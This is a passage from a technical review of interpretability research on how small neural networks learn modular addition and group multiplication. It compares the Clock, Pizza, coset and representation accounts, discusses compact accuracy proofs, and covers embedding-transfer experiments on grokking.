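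A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use, and this is where the approximation comes in. Zhong and colleagues' Model A uses frequency 15, whose wave repeats about every 59/15 = 3.93 numbers. Moving four numbers along takes one almost back to the same height, since 15·4 = 60 is one more than 59. If the wave peaks at 20 with a height of 1, it has height 0.994 at 16 and 24, and 0.977 at 12 and 28. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset:

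{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d},

where the step d satisfies fd = 1 modulo n if the frequency f and n share no factor. The approximate algorithm chooses a number of frequencies that grows like log n. For each one, it has neurons whose phases pick out approximate cosets containing the answer. Adding up their votes makes the correct answer stand out, because it is the only candidate near the peak at every frequency.

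The definition of an approximate coset is much looser than that of a coset. It doesn't limit the length of the run, and a wave that peaks at 20 is positive at 29 of the 59 numbers. McCracken and colleagues prove that a first-layer neuron with wave-shaped weights is active only on an approximate coset, but they also say that every such wave satisfies the definition. The theorem therefore adds little to the finding that the neurons respond to waves, and the argument depends mostly on how well waves fit.

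Their result on the number of frequencies is more informative. Suppose that a network picks m frequencies at random and adds up the waves cos(w(a+b−c)) with equal weights. The result states that the correct answer leads by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2−2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ=½ and δ≈0.16, the right side is ln n, which is 4.1 for n=59. The proof approximates 1 − cos θ by θ²/2, which is never smaller than 1 − cos θ and can be much larger, so the formula is better treated as an estimate. The logarithmic growth still holds, because the chance that m random cosines all stay close to 1 for any one wrong candidate falls exponentially with m, and there are only n−1 wrong candidates to rule out.

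In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly like log n, where n is the modulus. This held for moduli up to 4,999 in networks without attention and up to 4,013 in transformers with constant or ordinary attention. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings are an exception, because they use nearly all n/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either an embedding layer or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number, but they don't know why.

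However, the frequency count is weak evidence that Clock and Pizza combine numbers in the same way. The estimate uses the Clock's logits, which lack the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Adding this factor would change the leads, but the network would still need several frequencies, so two quite different combining steps should show similar growth in the frequency count.

McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with fitted waves. They trained networks with one to four hidden layers over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, using ten random seeds for each combination. In networks without attention, they could fit each neuron's input with one wave in a plus one in b, and in most settings all ten networks kept 100% accuracy. In transformers, this worked only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in a+b. The fits therefore provide a good deal of information about what the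 first layer receives, but they don't explain how the network combines those separate waves into a function of a+b, which happens after that point.

The evidence about cosets is mixed. Modulo 66, networks of every type used frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others, which McCracken and colleagues count as strong support for their theory. But modulo 91, which is 7·13, networks without attention used all frequencies about equally often over 100,000 seeds, just as they did modulo the prime 89. McCracken and colleagues count this as support too, as a sign that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli. Neither result can support the theory very strongly if both a preference for exact cosets and the lack of one count in its favour.

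McCracken and colleagues also examined Zhong and colleagues' own Models A and B. After they renumbered the inputs so that every wave had frequency 1, neurons from the two networks looked almost identical. But they describe their algorithm as a template that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can carry out. On that reading, Zhong and colleagues could be right about the circuits, and the two groups would be using the word "algorithm" differently.

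### Discs and doughnuts

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, by largely the same group, goes further and claims that the circuits are equivalent too. It compares four designs on addition modulo 59: the transformers with constant and with ordinary attention, and two networks without attention, one that adds the embeddings and one that concatenates them.

Its main theorem concerns all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency. Suppose the input to each of these neurons is

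cos(wa+φ₁) + cos(wb+φ₂).

Every such input is a weighted sum of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. If the phases φ₁ and φ₂ vary independently from neuron to neuron, the inputs depend on all four, and the p² pairs lie on a torus (the surface of a doughnut), with one circle for a and another for b. If φ₁ equals φ₂ in every neuron, the inputs depend only on cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the pairs fill a disc.

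Under these assumptions, the Clock's representation, a circle with one point for each value of a+b, is impossible, and the study concludes that "it does not occur naturally in practice". It is impossible because the neurons' inputs are assumed to be additive, while a wave in a+b is pure interaction. Those inputs may not be additive in a transformer with ordinary attention, because attention can multiply signals before they reach the neurons.

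They mostly do, according to the study. In one frequency group from each of Models A and B, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs. The Clock's circle would also need only two, so the shape of the points is better evidence than the number of dimensions. In Model B, the supposed Clock, the points filled a disc much like Model A's, and the neurons were most active on pairs with a close to b. The concatenating network needed four components, each explaining about a quarter of the variance, as the torus requires.

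But some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also received a wave in a+b, and an appendix describes attention as a "weak non-linearity". This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that two of four heads supplied products of waves. It suggests that these networks perform the Clock's multiplication, but that it is only part of how they combine their inputs.

For a larger comparison, the study trained hundreds of networks of each design (703, according to its appendix) and recorded the input pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most. If a neuron's two phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal a=b. The study's "torus distance" is the number of steps from the pair to the diagonal, on a grid whose opposite edges join. Modulo 13, the pair (1,7) is six steps away, the maximum.

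The study compares the distributions of these distances using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. The two kinds of transformer differed by 0.07. They differed from the adding network by 0.30 and 0.39, and from the concatenating network by 0.63 and 0.57. On this measure, switching from constant to ordinary attention makes a small but statistically significant difference. The measure covers how each neuron weighs a against b, but not what the output weights do with the result.

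The study also recomputed Zhong and colleagues' scores, this time using every triple for gradient symmetricity. Neither score always separated transformers with constant attention from those with ordinary attention. The adding and concatenating networks scored near opposite extremes, and transformers with ordinary attention spread over a wide range in between. These results are a fair objection to treating the scores as a test of a network's architecture or algorithm.

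It doesn't show that the two kinds of transformer are alike. The discrepancy between them was 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.77 for gradient symmetricity, which the study's table labels a very strong difference. Yet the text calls them "very close to each other under all metrics". Discrepancies for different scores are not strictly comparable, but 0.77 does not seem close. Zhong and colleagues also did not claim that attention alone decides whether a network becomes a Clock or a Pizza, since in their experiments the transition also depends on width and some full-attention networks are Pizzas.

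Finally, the study counted holes in the activations of networks with one to three hidden layers, using 100 seeds for each. Both kinds of transformer usually had a disc in the first layer and a disc or a circle later, while the concatenating network went from a torus to a circle. Like the topological measures of grokking, these counts don't depend on which input pair each point represents, so they can't show that the later circle is ordered by a+b.

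### When two algorithms count as the same

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue in a related conference abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, that both kinds of transformer contain both patterns, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like waves in a+b in later layers and in the logits. The second part must be true, because every network that adds correctly has an interaction in its logits, and for a network built on waves the natural one is a wave in a+b. Zhong and colleagues claimed more specifically that in a Clock the wave exists before the ReLU neurons act.

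To address the choice of level, McCracken and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (the computational level), the procedure that solves it (the algorithmic level) and the parts that carry out the procedure (the implementational level). They place their approximate theorem at the computational level. But any two networks with perfect accuracy solve the same problem, so a match at that level doesn't bear on whether Clock and Pizza are different procedures. The theorem is more specific than "these networks add", because it specifies waves, a small number of frequencies and a vote. It therefore seems to fall between Marr's first two levels, where it can be true of both networks even if their procedures differ.

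The Clock and Pizza formulas are different functions that need different operations, and they give (4,4) and (1,7) different leads modulo 13. It is less clear that trained networks fall into two corresponding kinds. Zhong and colleagues found intermediate scores and allowed that some networks might be hybrids. Model B has Clock-like logits even though its neurons receive something close to the Pizza's disc. Yip and colleagues' main network had constant attention, yet its complete logits fitted the formula without the Pizza factor better than the one with it. In both designs, the pattern in the logits can therefore differ from what the method of combining would suggest.

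It may be more useful to measure how much of each operation a network performs at each frequency. An interchange intervention could do this. For addition modulo 13, one could take the vector that reaches the neurons in a run on (4,4) and replace only its frequency-1 part with the same part from a run on (1,7). Both pairs sum to 8, so nothing should change in a Clock. In a Pizza, that frequency's contribution to the logit of 8 should fall from 1 to 0.12, even if the other frequencies keep the answer correct. In a hybrid, the drop would be smaller, and its size would indicate how much of the combining happens before the neurons.

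## Networks that multiply permutations

In modular addition, 8+6 equals 6+8, so a network can add correctly without keeping track of which number came first. But when permutations, or rearrangements, are combined, their order can change the result. Swapping the first two places of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB. A network that learns a table of permutations therefore needs a code for each one and must combine the codes in the right order.

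Both kinds of table come from groups. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members into a member of the set. One member, the identity, changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo p form a group under addition. The 120 permutations of five objects form the group S₅, whose table has 14,400 cells. Below, ab means "first do b, then a", and b(i) is the place to which b moves the object in place i.

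Three research teams trained the same kind of network on this table, with separate embeddings for the left and right inputs and one layer of ReLU neurons. They gave three different accounts of how it works.

### Matrices and cosets

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined member. For three objects, let s swap the first two places and t the last two. With semicolons between rows, their matrices are

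S = [0 1 0; 1 0 0; 0 0 1] and T = [1 0 0; 0 0 1; 0 1 0],

and the product TS = [0 1 0; 0 0 1; 1 0 0] turns the column (A, B, C) into (B, C, A), as it should.

Permutation matrices never change the total of the numbers they rearrange. Removing this constant part leaves smaller matrices, 2×2 for three objects and 4×4 for five, which can't be split further. Mathematicians call these irreducible representations. S₅ has seven, including the 4×4 "standard" representation and the "sign", a single number that is +1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd one. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by the angle wa, with entries cos wa and ±sin wa, and each frequency gives a representation.

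Cosets are equal-sized classes into which the members of a group can be divided. Of the six permutations of three objects, two leave the object in place 3 there, two move it to place 1 and two move it to place 2. The first pair is a subgroup, which is a smaller group within the group, and the three pairs are its cosets. Sorting the permutations by which object arrives in place 3 also gives three pairs, but only the first pair is the same.

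The entry in row j and column i of a permutation matrix is 1 if the permutation moves the object in place i to place j, and 0 otherwise. Each entry therefore also shows whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset, the set of all permutations that move the object in place i to place j.

### Storing matrices and multiplying them

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, propose that the network stores the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) in its embeddings, multiplies them in its neurons to get ρ(ab), and gives candidate c the logit

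tr(ρ(ab) · ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when abc⁻¹ is the identity, which means that c = ab. For modular addition it equals 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

In the S₅ network studied most closely, the sign and standard representations accounted for practically all the variance in both embeddings. This is very clear evidence of how the network represents each input, but the same matrices would be just as useful for computing ba as for computing ab.

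The evidence about the product comes from the neurons and logits. In the 119 neurons devoted to the standard representation, the entries of ρ(a) explained 39.6% of the variance, those of ρ(b) 37.1% and those of ρ(ab) only 11.3%. But removing the standard ρ(ab) component raised the loss from 2.4·10⁻⁶ to 7.55, while removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) components made no difference. The traces for the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Chughtai and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven groups, where ρ(ab) explained 8% to 17% of the variance in the neurons.

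These results show that the neurons contain the right function of the pair, but not that the network computed it by multiplying matrices. Chughtai and colleagues worked out the multiplication explicitly only for representations that consist of a single number, such as the sign. They left open how a ReLU layer would multiply two 4×4 matrices.

### Comparing places

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on the permutations of six objects. Each neuron in these networks adds two numbers before its ReLU, one from the left input and one from the right. In the vast majority of neurons, each number was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

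Take a neuron that tests whether ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The right input b moves it to place b(5). The left input a then has to move it from there to place 1, so ab passes the test exactly if b(5) = a⁻¹(1). The neuron assigns the numbers v = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) to the five places and computes

ReLU(v at a⁻¹(1) − v at b(5)).

The difference is zero if the two places match, which happens in 5 of the 25 combinations. The ReLU also outputs zero for the 10 combinations with a negative difference, but a second neuron with the opposite signs can detect those. If either neuron is active, ab doesn't move the object from place 5 to place 1, so the output weights can favour the other candidates. The answers to all 25 questions of this type identify ab, and no step multiplies matrices.

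The coset pattern concerns each of the two numbers separately, so it is evidence about single inputs. It is compatible with the matrix account, because the number that this neuron receives from a is a sum of the entries in the first row of a's permutation matrix, weighted by v. That number is therefore both constant on cosets and, up to a constant, a combination of matrix entries. Finding either property in the embeddings can't show which operation the network performs next.

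The question can't be settled from the logits in this case either. For the standard representation, tr ρ(abc⁻¹) is the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place, minus 1. A network that counts shared cosets would therefore produce the same logits as one that computes traces. Stander and colleagues make a similar point about the correlation between traces and logits. They also found no stored matrices other than the sign. They note that S₅ has 156 subgroups but far fewer irreducible representations, so the two descriptions can't be equivalent in general.

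Stander and colleagues' interventions test how the inputs combine. Accuracy fell to zero when they flipped the sign of the numbers from one input, but stayed at 100% when they flipped both. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value also left accuracy at 100% and cut the average loss from 2.0·10⁻⁶ to 3.7·10⁻¹³. They count this as evidence for cosets, since the matrix account doesn't predict it. But He and colleagues' network for addition modulo 23 also stayed at 100% with the absolute value, and because 23 is prime, that group has no subgroups except the identity alone and the whole group. The result suggests that sums near zero carry information, but not necessarily about cosets.

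### The same five numbers in every neuron

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, confirmed both earlier observations about single neurons and examined how the weights of different neurons are related. In many networks, the standard representation has at least one neuron for each of the 25 questions "does ab move place i to place j?", and all of these neurons use the same five numbers v.

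Apart from scaling and a constant that is the same for every candidate, the logit of c from such a set is

L_c = − Σ_i ReLU(v at a⁻¹(c(i)) − v at b(i)).

If c = ab, then a⁻¹(c(i)) is b(i), and all five terms are zero. For any other c, a⁻¹(c(i)) and b(i) differ for at least one i. The five differences add up to zero, because both a⁻¹(c(i)) and b(i) run through all five places. As long as the numbers in v are distinct, some difference must be positive, which lowers L_c. So the correct answer always has the largest logit. If each neuron had its own v, the differences for a wrong candidate might all be zero or negative, and that candidate could tie with the correct answer.

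The formula also accounts for Stander and colleagues' interventions. Since the differences add up to zero, reversing all their signs leaves the sum of the ReLUs unchanged, and the reported loss stayed the same to three digits. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value doubles every lead, which roughly squares a very small loss and would bring it to about 4·10⁻¹². The measured loss was about a tenth of that, so the formula predicts the direction of the change but only roughly its size.

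Wu and colleagues state the result for other representations too, using what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the representation matrices only permute. For the standard representation of S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron has two vectors p and q from this set, and shares a third vector u with the other neurons in its circuit. Its three kinds of weight are

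left: pᵀρ(a)u, right: −uᵀρ(b)q, output: −pᵀρ(c)q.

Adding up all pairs (p,q) gives logits that depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹. Applying the same permutation after both a and c, or before both b and c, therefore leaves the logit unchanged. This symmetry holds for each input separately, and Wu and colleagues call it bi-equivariance. In modular addition it would mean that the logit depends only on a+b−c. The Clock formula has this property, but the Pizza formula doesn't, because it has a factor that depends on a−b. A network can therefore always be right without being bi-equivariant. A bi-equivariant network can also often be wrong, for example if its logits depend only on the sign, because it then can't distinguish between the 60 permutations in S₅ that share a sign.

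For a single input weight of a neuron, the ρ-set description is equivalent to the two earlier observations together. It adds two things about the product, the link between the left, right and output weights and the vector u that all the neurons share. It also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation more often than another one of the same size. The standard one needs 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10² = 100.

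### Guarantees from the three explanations

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning them into compact proofs, which guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealized network and finds a lower limit on the correct answer's lead over the other answers in that network. It then calculates how far the real network's logits could be from the idealized ones. If the lead is bigger than this distance for a pair of permutations, the real network must get that pair right. The idealized network is bi-equivariant, so its lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs, and running it on one pair is enough to find the lead.

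Wu and colleagues tested this on 100 networks trained on S₅. Checking every pair took 2.20 seconds per network, while the program based on ρ-sets took 0.75 seconds. The ρ-set program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. For roughly half the networks it gave an uninformative guarantee of 0%, and the average guarantee was 50.4%. The program based on cosets gave 0% for every network, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the matrix account alone either.

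Checking every pair gave an average accuracy of 100%, even where the guarantee was 0%. The coset explanation says that neurons are constant on cosets but doesn't specify which number a neuron assigns to each coset, and the program has to use the worst case for anything unspecified. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions were stricter than necessary. The zeros show that the version of the explanation they formalized is too incomplete to guarantee the answers. It can still be partly right, because the numbers that reach each neuron in the ρ-set formula are also constant on cosets.

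Wu and colleagues examined the networks on which the ρ-set program failed. In many of them, the vector u varied between neurons or some pairs (p,q) had no neuron. The average guarantee was 91.7% in the 55 networks without either defect. The networks where u varied also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution.

A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because a badly wrong explanation would produce an idealized network too far from the real network to give a high guarantee. But it doesn't show that no other explanation works, since a different one could lead to an equally good bound. The ρ-set account also covers only about half of the networks trained on this one group, while both earlier observations about single neurons held in all of them.

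### What training provably produces

The three accounts describe networks after training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, which also covers groups where order matters, proves what training does to individual neurons that square their input. A simplified version of the loss describes training well while the network's outputs are small. Under this simplified loss, each neuron starts from random weights and, with probability 1, ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different).

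The theorem also describes how each neuron combines its inputs. Within the neuron's representation, its left, right and output weights each have a coefficient matrix. Each of these matrices has rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. The output matrix is a positive multiple of the right matrix times the left matrix. For modular addition, this becomes the familiar rule that the output phase is the sum of the two input phases.

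The neurons that Wu and colleagues found satisfy this rule, even though they use a ReLU. Their left and right coefficient matrices are u·pᵀ and −q·uᵀ. The right matrix times the left is −|u|²·q·pᵀ, a positive multiple of the output matrix −q·pᵀ. But the theorem doesn't restrict p and q to a finite set of vectors, so it doesn't explain why the neurons are constant on cosets.

The theory also doesn't establish whether the neurons together always give the right answer when order matters. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a plainer account of the same work, lists perfect accuracy and the speed of learning only among its results for commutative groups. Training used the complete table, so the theory doesn't address held-out pairs.

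### Longer sequences

With more than two inputs, a network can combine them in different orders of operation without changing how it represents each one. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, study networks that have to multiply a sequence of k group members. With a single hidden layer, the network combines all k at once. For addition modulo n, they show that

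(k+1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊n/2⌋

neurons are enough if each neuron raises its input to the power k. For n=113 that is 336 neurons for two numbers, but 315,392 for ten. They also prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable in general for networks with one hidden layer.

Because group multiplication is associative, a network can avoid this growth by working in steps. A recurrent network, which reuses the same weights at each step, can multiply the first two members, multiply the result by the third, and so on, so it doesn't need to be wider for longer sequences. A deeper network can multiply neighbouring pairs in parallel and then combine the results in the same way, which takes about log₂k layers. Both constructions reuse a network that multiplies two members, so they rely on the same irreducible representations.

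Marchetti and colleagues constructed these solutions by hand and did not prove that training finds them. They offer partial evidence from recurrent networks trained on one type of commutative group, where the learned weights mostly kept different representations separate, as in the construction.

They do analyse training for networks with one hidden layer, starting from weights close to zero. The network learns one representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group members. With one-hot inputs, representations with smaller matrices have an advantage, which is slight for two inputs and grows with the length of the sequence. This rule can't explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one 4×4 representation of S₅ more often than the other, because it ranks them equally. The number of neurons that each needs in a ReLU layer is a better explanation.

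### Multiplying numbers that have no inverse

The nonzero numbers modulo a prime form a group under multiplication, but their usual order hides the group's structure. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 = 3² by 6 = 3³, one can add the exponents, called discrete logarithms, and get 3⁵, which is 5. Nguyen (2026) recounts in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that earlier work on trained transformers found all frequencies and no sparse pattern for multiplication, while a separate derivation of suitable weights contained the discrete logarithm. A network's representation can therefore look disorderly simply because the researcher has put the inputs in the wrong order.

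With a composite modulus, some numbers have no inverse. Modulo 15, for example, 4·3 and 14·3 both equal 12, so multiplication by 3 can't be undone. 12 has no inverse either, so ρ(12⁻¹) doesn't exist, and the matrix account can't explain how 12 is scored as a candidate in the usual way.

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, propose that the network sorts numbers into classes by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. If no perfect square greater than 1 divides the modulus, each class is a group with its own identity. Modulo 15, the class {3, 6, 9, 12} has 6 as its identity, because multiplying any member by 6 leaves it unchanged. The inverse of 12 within this class is 3, since 12·3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15. On this account, the network first identifies the class of the product, then scores the candidates in that class with the trace formula, using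 inverses within the class.

They tested the idea on a transformer trained on 30% of the multiplication table modulo 165, which has eight classes. In the embeddings, a few frequencies explained between 94% and 99% of the variance in each of the five largest classes, which is evidence about how the network represents single numbers. The attention weights of one head varied in blocks that follow the classes of the two inputs, which is consistent with sorting by class. For the product, the trace formula explained between 71% and 99% of the variance in the logits, depending on the class.

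The logit result is weaker than it looks. Each fit covers only candidates from the correct class, so it doesn't test whether the network identifies that class. The best fit, 99.4%, is for a class with two numbers, 55 and 110, and the worst is for the numbers that have ordinary inverses, where the original matrix account should apply directly. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and leave the question of how the neurons combine their inputs to future work. The matrix account of permutations also doesn't explain that step, and several different mechanisms could carry it out.

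## Giving a network the right input representation in advance

If a network needs only a good code for each input, then supplying that code before training should let it learn the right operation directly. Researchers have tried this with codes written by hand and with codes copied from other trained networks. The results depend on the operation and on how much of the combining step the researchers also supply.

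### Embeddings that the design already adds

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, argue that generalization comes from structured embeddings. Their model network adds the embeddings of its two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that turns it into an answer. In ordinary addition, 1+4 = 2+3. If

E₁ + E₄ = E₂ + E₃,

the four embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram, and the decoder receives the same vector for both pairs. Once it has learned the answer to (1,4), it gets (2,3) right even if that pair never appeared in training. Liu and colleagues measure the quality of the embeddings by the share of all such parallelograms that hold to within a small tolerance.

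Their "effective theory" ignores most details of the network and treats training as a process that moves the embeddings so as to reduce

Σ ‖E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n‖² / Σ ‖E_k‖².

The sum in the numerator runs over cases where i+j = m+n and both pairs are in the training set. The division stops the embeddings from shrinking to zero. With enough training pairs, the embeddings must end up evenly spaced along a line, so the theory also predicts how much data the network needs.

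The theory can explain generalization by the embeddings alone because the network adds them by design and doesn't have to learn to do so. The same design makes subtraction impossible, since E_a + E_b is the same vector for (a,b) and (b,a), while a−b and b−a usually differ.

Parallelograms don't quite fit modular addition either. If the equation held for all pairs whose sums have the same remainder, the steps E₁−E₀, E₂−E₁ and so on, through E₀−E_{p−1}, would all be equal. These steps sum to zero, so each would have to be zero, and all the numbers would share one embedding. On a circle, as in the Pizza algorithm, pairs with the same answer generally have different midpoints, so the decoder must do part of the combining even when the network is given a perfect circle and built-in addition.

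### Codes from a formula and from a smaller network

A fairer test lets the network learn to combine the inputs itself. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a ReLU network without attention on 25% of the addition table modulo 113. They used four codes for the numbers: the usual one-hot code, binary digits, a Fourier code with cosines and sines at seven frequencies, and the vector that an OpenAI text-embedding model produces for each number. They tuned the training settings separately for each code.

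With the one-hot and text-embedding codes, the network memorized first and generalized much later. With binary digits it improved gradually on held-out pairs, and with the Fourier code it reached perfect accuracy on training and held-out pairs at the same time. The Fourier result is the clearest evidence in favour of the embedding, because the formula for the cosines contains no answers and would suit subtraction just as well. The network still had to learn the operation from the training pairs, but did so without a noticeable delay. Binary digits didn't prevent the delay when the task was multiplication.

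GrokTransfer, proposed by Xu and colleagues, is meant for tasks where nobody knows a good way to encode the inputs. They first train a small donor network on the same training pairs. They then copy its embedding table A into a larger receiver and multiply it by a random matrix B to get vectors of the right length, leaving both A and B trainable. For addition and multiplication modulo 113, the donor has embeddings of 4 numbers and 16 neurons per layer, and the receiver has embeddings of 128 numbers and 512 neurons per layer. Receivers with a donor's embeddings started improving on held-out pairs almost at once, while the same networks trained from scratch improved only after the usual long delay.

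Xu and colleagues measure the delay as the number of epochs between the first time a network gets 95% of the training pairs right and the first time it gets 95% of the held-out pairs right. They took the donor's embeddings at eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000 and trained a receiver with each set for 10,000 epochs. The receiver came close to perfect accuracy with little delay only if the donor had generalized. The product A·B restricts the receiver's embeddings to four dimensions, but this restriction alone does not explain the faster learning, because embeddings taken early in the donor's training impose the same restriction and help much less.

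The donor doesn't have to generalize fully. With transformers as receivers, Xu and colleagues copied the embeddings when the donor first reached 30% accuracy on held-out pairs. (Mirrored pairs alone could account for about 25%.) A two-layer transformer then had a delay of 46 epochs, compared with 1,119 for GrokFast, a method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient. Training the donor and an eight-layer receiver took 74 seconds in total, compared with 393 seconds for training the eight-layer transformer from scratch.

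Xu and colleagues also report success on two tasks that don't really test a per-input code. In one, the label is the product of two numbers, each +1 or −1, and the remaining 79,998 numbers in the input are noise. They transfer the donor's first layer, which has already begun to combine the inputs by computing weighted sums such as x₁−x₂. A donor with three neurons can get at most 75% of the labels right, but they prove that, under some assumptions, a wide receiver network using its three sums almost certainly learns the task in one update.

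With only one donor neuron, the transfer fails. The difference x₁−x₂ separates the labels well, since it is close to 0 when the label is +1 and close to 2 or −2 when the label is −1. But the receiver adds no constants before its ReLUs, so when its input is a single number, the sign of its output can depend only on the sign of that number. The later layers therefore can't use x₁−x₂ to tell the labels apart.

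### Copying the combining layers as well

*Beyond Embedding Transfer* (Jia, 2026) reports over 2,800 training runs, many of which copy other parts of the donor network as well as its embeddings. In one set, the donors were one-layer transformers that had learned a+b modulo 113, and the receivers were trained on 2a+b with 20% of the pairs. The operations are closely related, but the donor's embeddings don't fit exactly, because a wave in 2a+b at frequency k requires frequency 2k from a and frequency k from b. Jia rescaled all copied weights to the size of fresh random ones so that any benefit would come from their pattern and not their size.

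In the table below, the "block" consists of the attention and neuron layers. Each figure is an average over 12 runs, and runs that didn't succeed count as 30,000.

| Parts copied from the donor | Steps to a stable accuracy of 90% | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27,950 | 2 of 12 |
| block | 30,000 | 0 of 12 |
| embeddings | 4,221 | 12 of 12 |
| output weights | 2,596 | 12 of 12 |
| embeddings and output weights | 1,675 | 12 of 12 |
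| embeddings and block | 1,354 | 12 of 12 |
| block and output weights | 1,158 | 12 of 12 |
| all three | 1,058 | 12 of 12 |

The figures include 1,000 steps for which accuracy had to stay at 90% or above. Receivers with all three parts therefore reached that level in about 50 steps, and those with only the embeddings in about 3,200.

Transferring the embeddings alone removes most of the delay, which agrees with GrokTransfer. But in this network, transferring the output weights alone works better, while transferring the block alone doesn't help. A receiver with the donor's block and output weights does almost as well with fresh random embeddings as with the donor's. New embeddings seem to adapt to a working combining step about as easily as a new combining step adapts to working embeddings.

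In two-layer transformers, copying the embeddings became essential. Average accuracy over the first 5,000 steps was 92% when all parts were copied, 78% when all but the blocks were copied, and 2.5% when all but the embeddings were copied. Copying the blocks cut the time to reach 95% accuracy from 1,283 steps to 158.

Many of these fast-learning networks later lost accuracy. In the two-layer receivers with all parts copied, accuracy fell from 97.8% to an average low of 19.2% as training continued. Jia then restored the earlier weights in one part of the network at a time. Restoring the blocks, the layers that combine the inputs, raised accuracy to 65.5%, but restoring the embeddings and output weights lowered it to 11.9%, so most of the damage was in the blocks. Since the recovery was only partial, some of the damage may lie in how the parts work together.

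Transfer worked less well when order mattered. Jia trained donors to multiply permutations of five objects and receivers to compute aba⁻¹, which means undoing a, doing b and then redoing a. The answer always has the same cycle type as b. For example, if b only swaps two objects, so does aba⁻¹, though usually different ones. A network can therefore predict the answer's cycle type from b alone. One group of receivers with all parts copied got the cycle type right 99.4% of the time but the exact permutation only 33.9% of the time. They were using a to some extent, because a network that knew only b's cycle type could get the exact permutation right at most 5.8% of the time. When Jia replaced a with a different permutation, exact accuracy dropped to 5.4%, while accuracy on the cycle type barely changed.

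With the attention heads arranged differently and the same number of weights, networks trained from scratch reached 98.5% on this task. Networks given the donor's embeddings and output weights did worse, at 86.0%, and those with all parts copied reached 66.1%. Tripling the width of the neuron layer raised these two figures to 97.0% and 95.0%. Jia suggests that a network trained from scratch can adjust its code and its combining step to each other, whereas one given a ready-made code needs more neurons to use it.

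### A code made for another operation

Furuta and colleagues moved frozen embeddings and network bodies between operations modulo 97, which showed how well a code learned for one operation serves another. Embeddings from addition and subtraction were interchangeable, but embeddings from multiplication hindered both of those operations, and theirs hindered multiplication. Some of the mismatched parts slowed learning even when the training set covered 90% of the table. With a small training set, however, a frozen body that had learned addition sped up multiplication, and vice versa.

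Discrete logarithms would explain both results, because they turn multiplication into addition. New embeddings can arrange the nonzero numbers on a circle by logarithm, so that later layers trained on addition can do the rest. If the embeddings are frozen in the ordinary order, the later layers must rearrange the numbers themselves. Furuta and colleagues' networks learned all three operations with frozen random embeddings, so embeddings ordered for the wrong operation may be worse than random ones. This could be because embeddings trained on addition use only a few circles, while random vectors keep the numbers well apart in every direction.

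Freezing also makes the test stricter than ordinary transfer. Jia trained donor networks to add two handwritten digits modulo 10 from their images, and receiver networks to subtract them. Copying the addition blocks as well as the image code and output weights cut the time to reach a stable accuracy from 400 steps to 158. Blocks that can't subtract while frozen may still be a good starting point for learning to subtract.

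For polynomials, Furuta and colleagues found that transfer from the elementary operations worked for some linear expressions but rarely for expressions of higher degree. Yet transformers trained from scratch learned several higher-degree expressions, and some of these are simple operations on relabelled numbers. For instance, a²+b² is the sum of two squares, and

ab + a + b = (a+1)(b+1) − 1

is a product of two shifted numbers. Relabelling concerns one number at a time, so trainable embeddings can do it, but embeddings frozen after learning addition have the wrong labels. No such relabelling is apparent for x³+xy²+y, which Power and colleagues' networks only memorized.

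### A product beyond the reach of the input code

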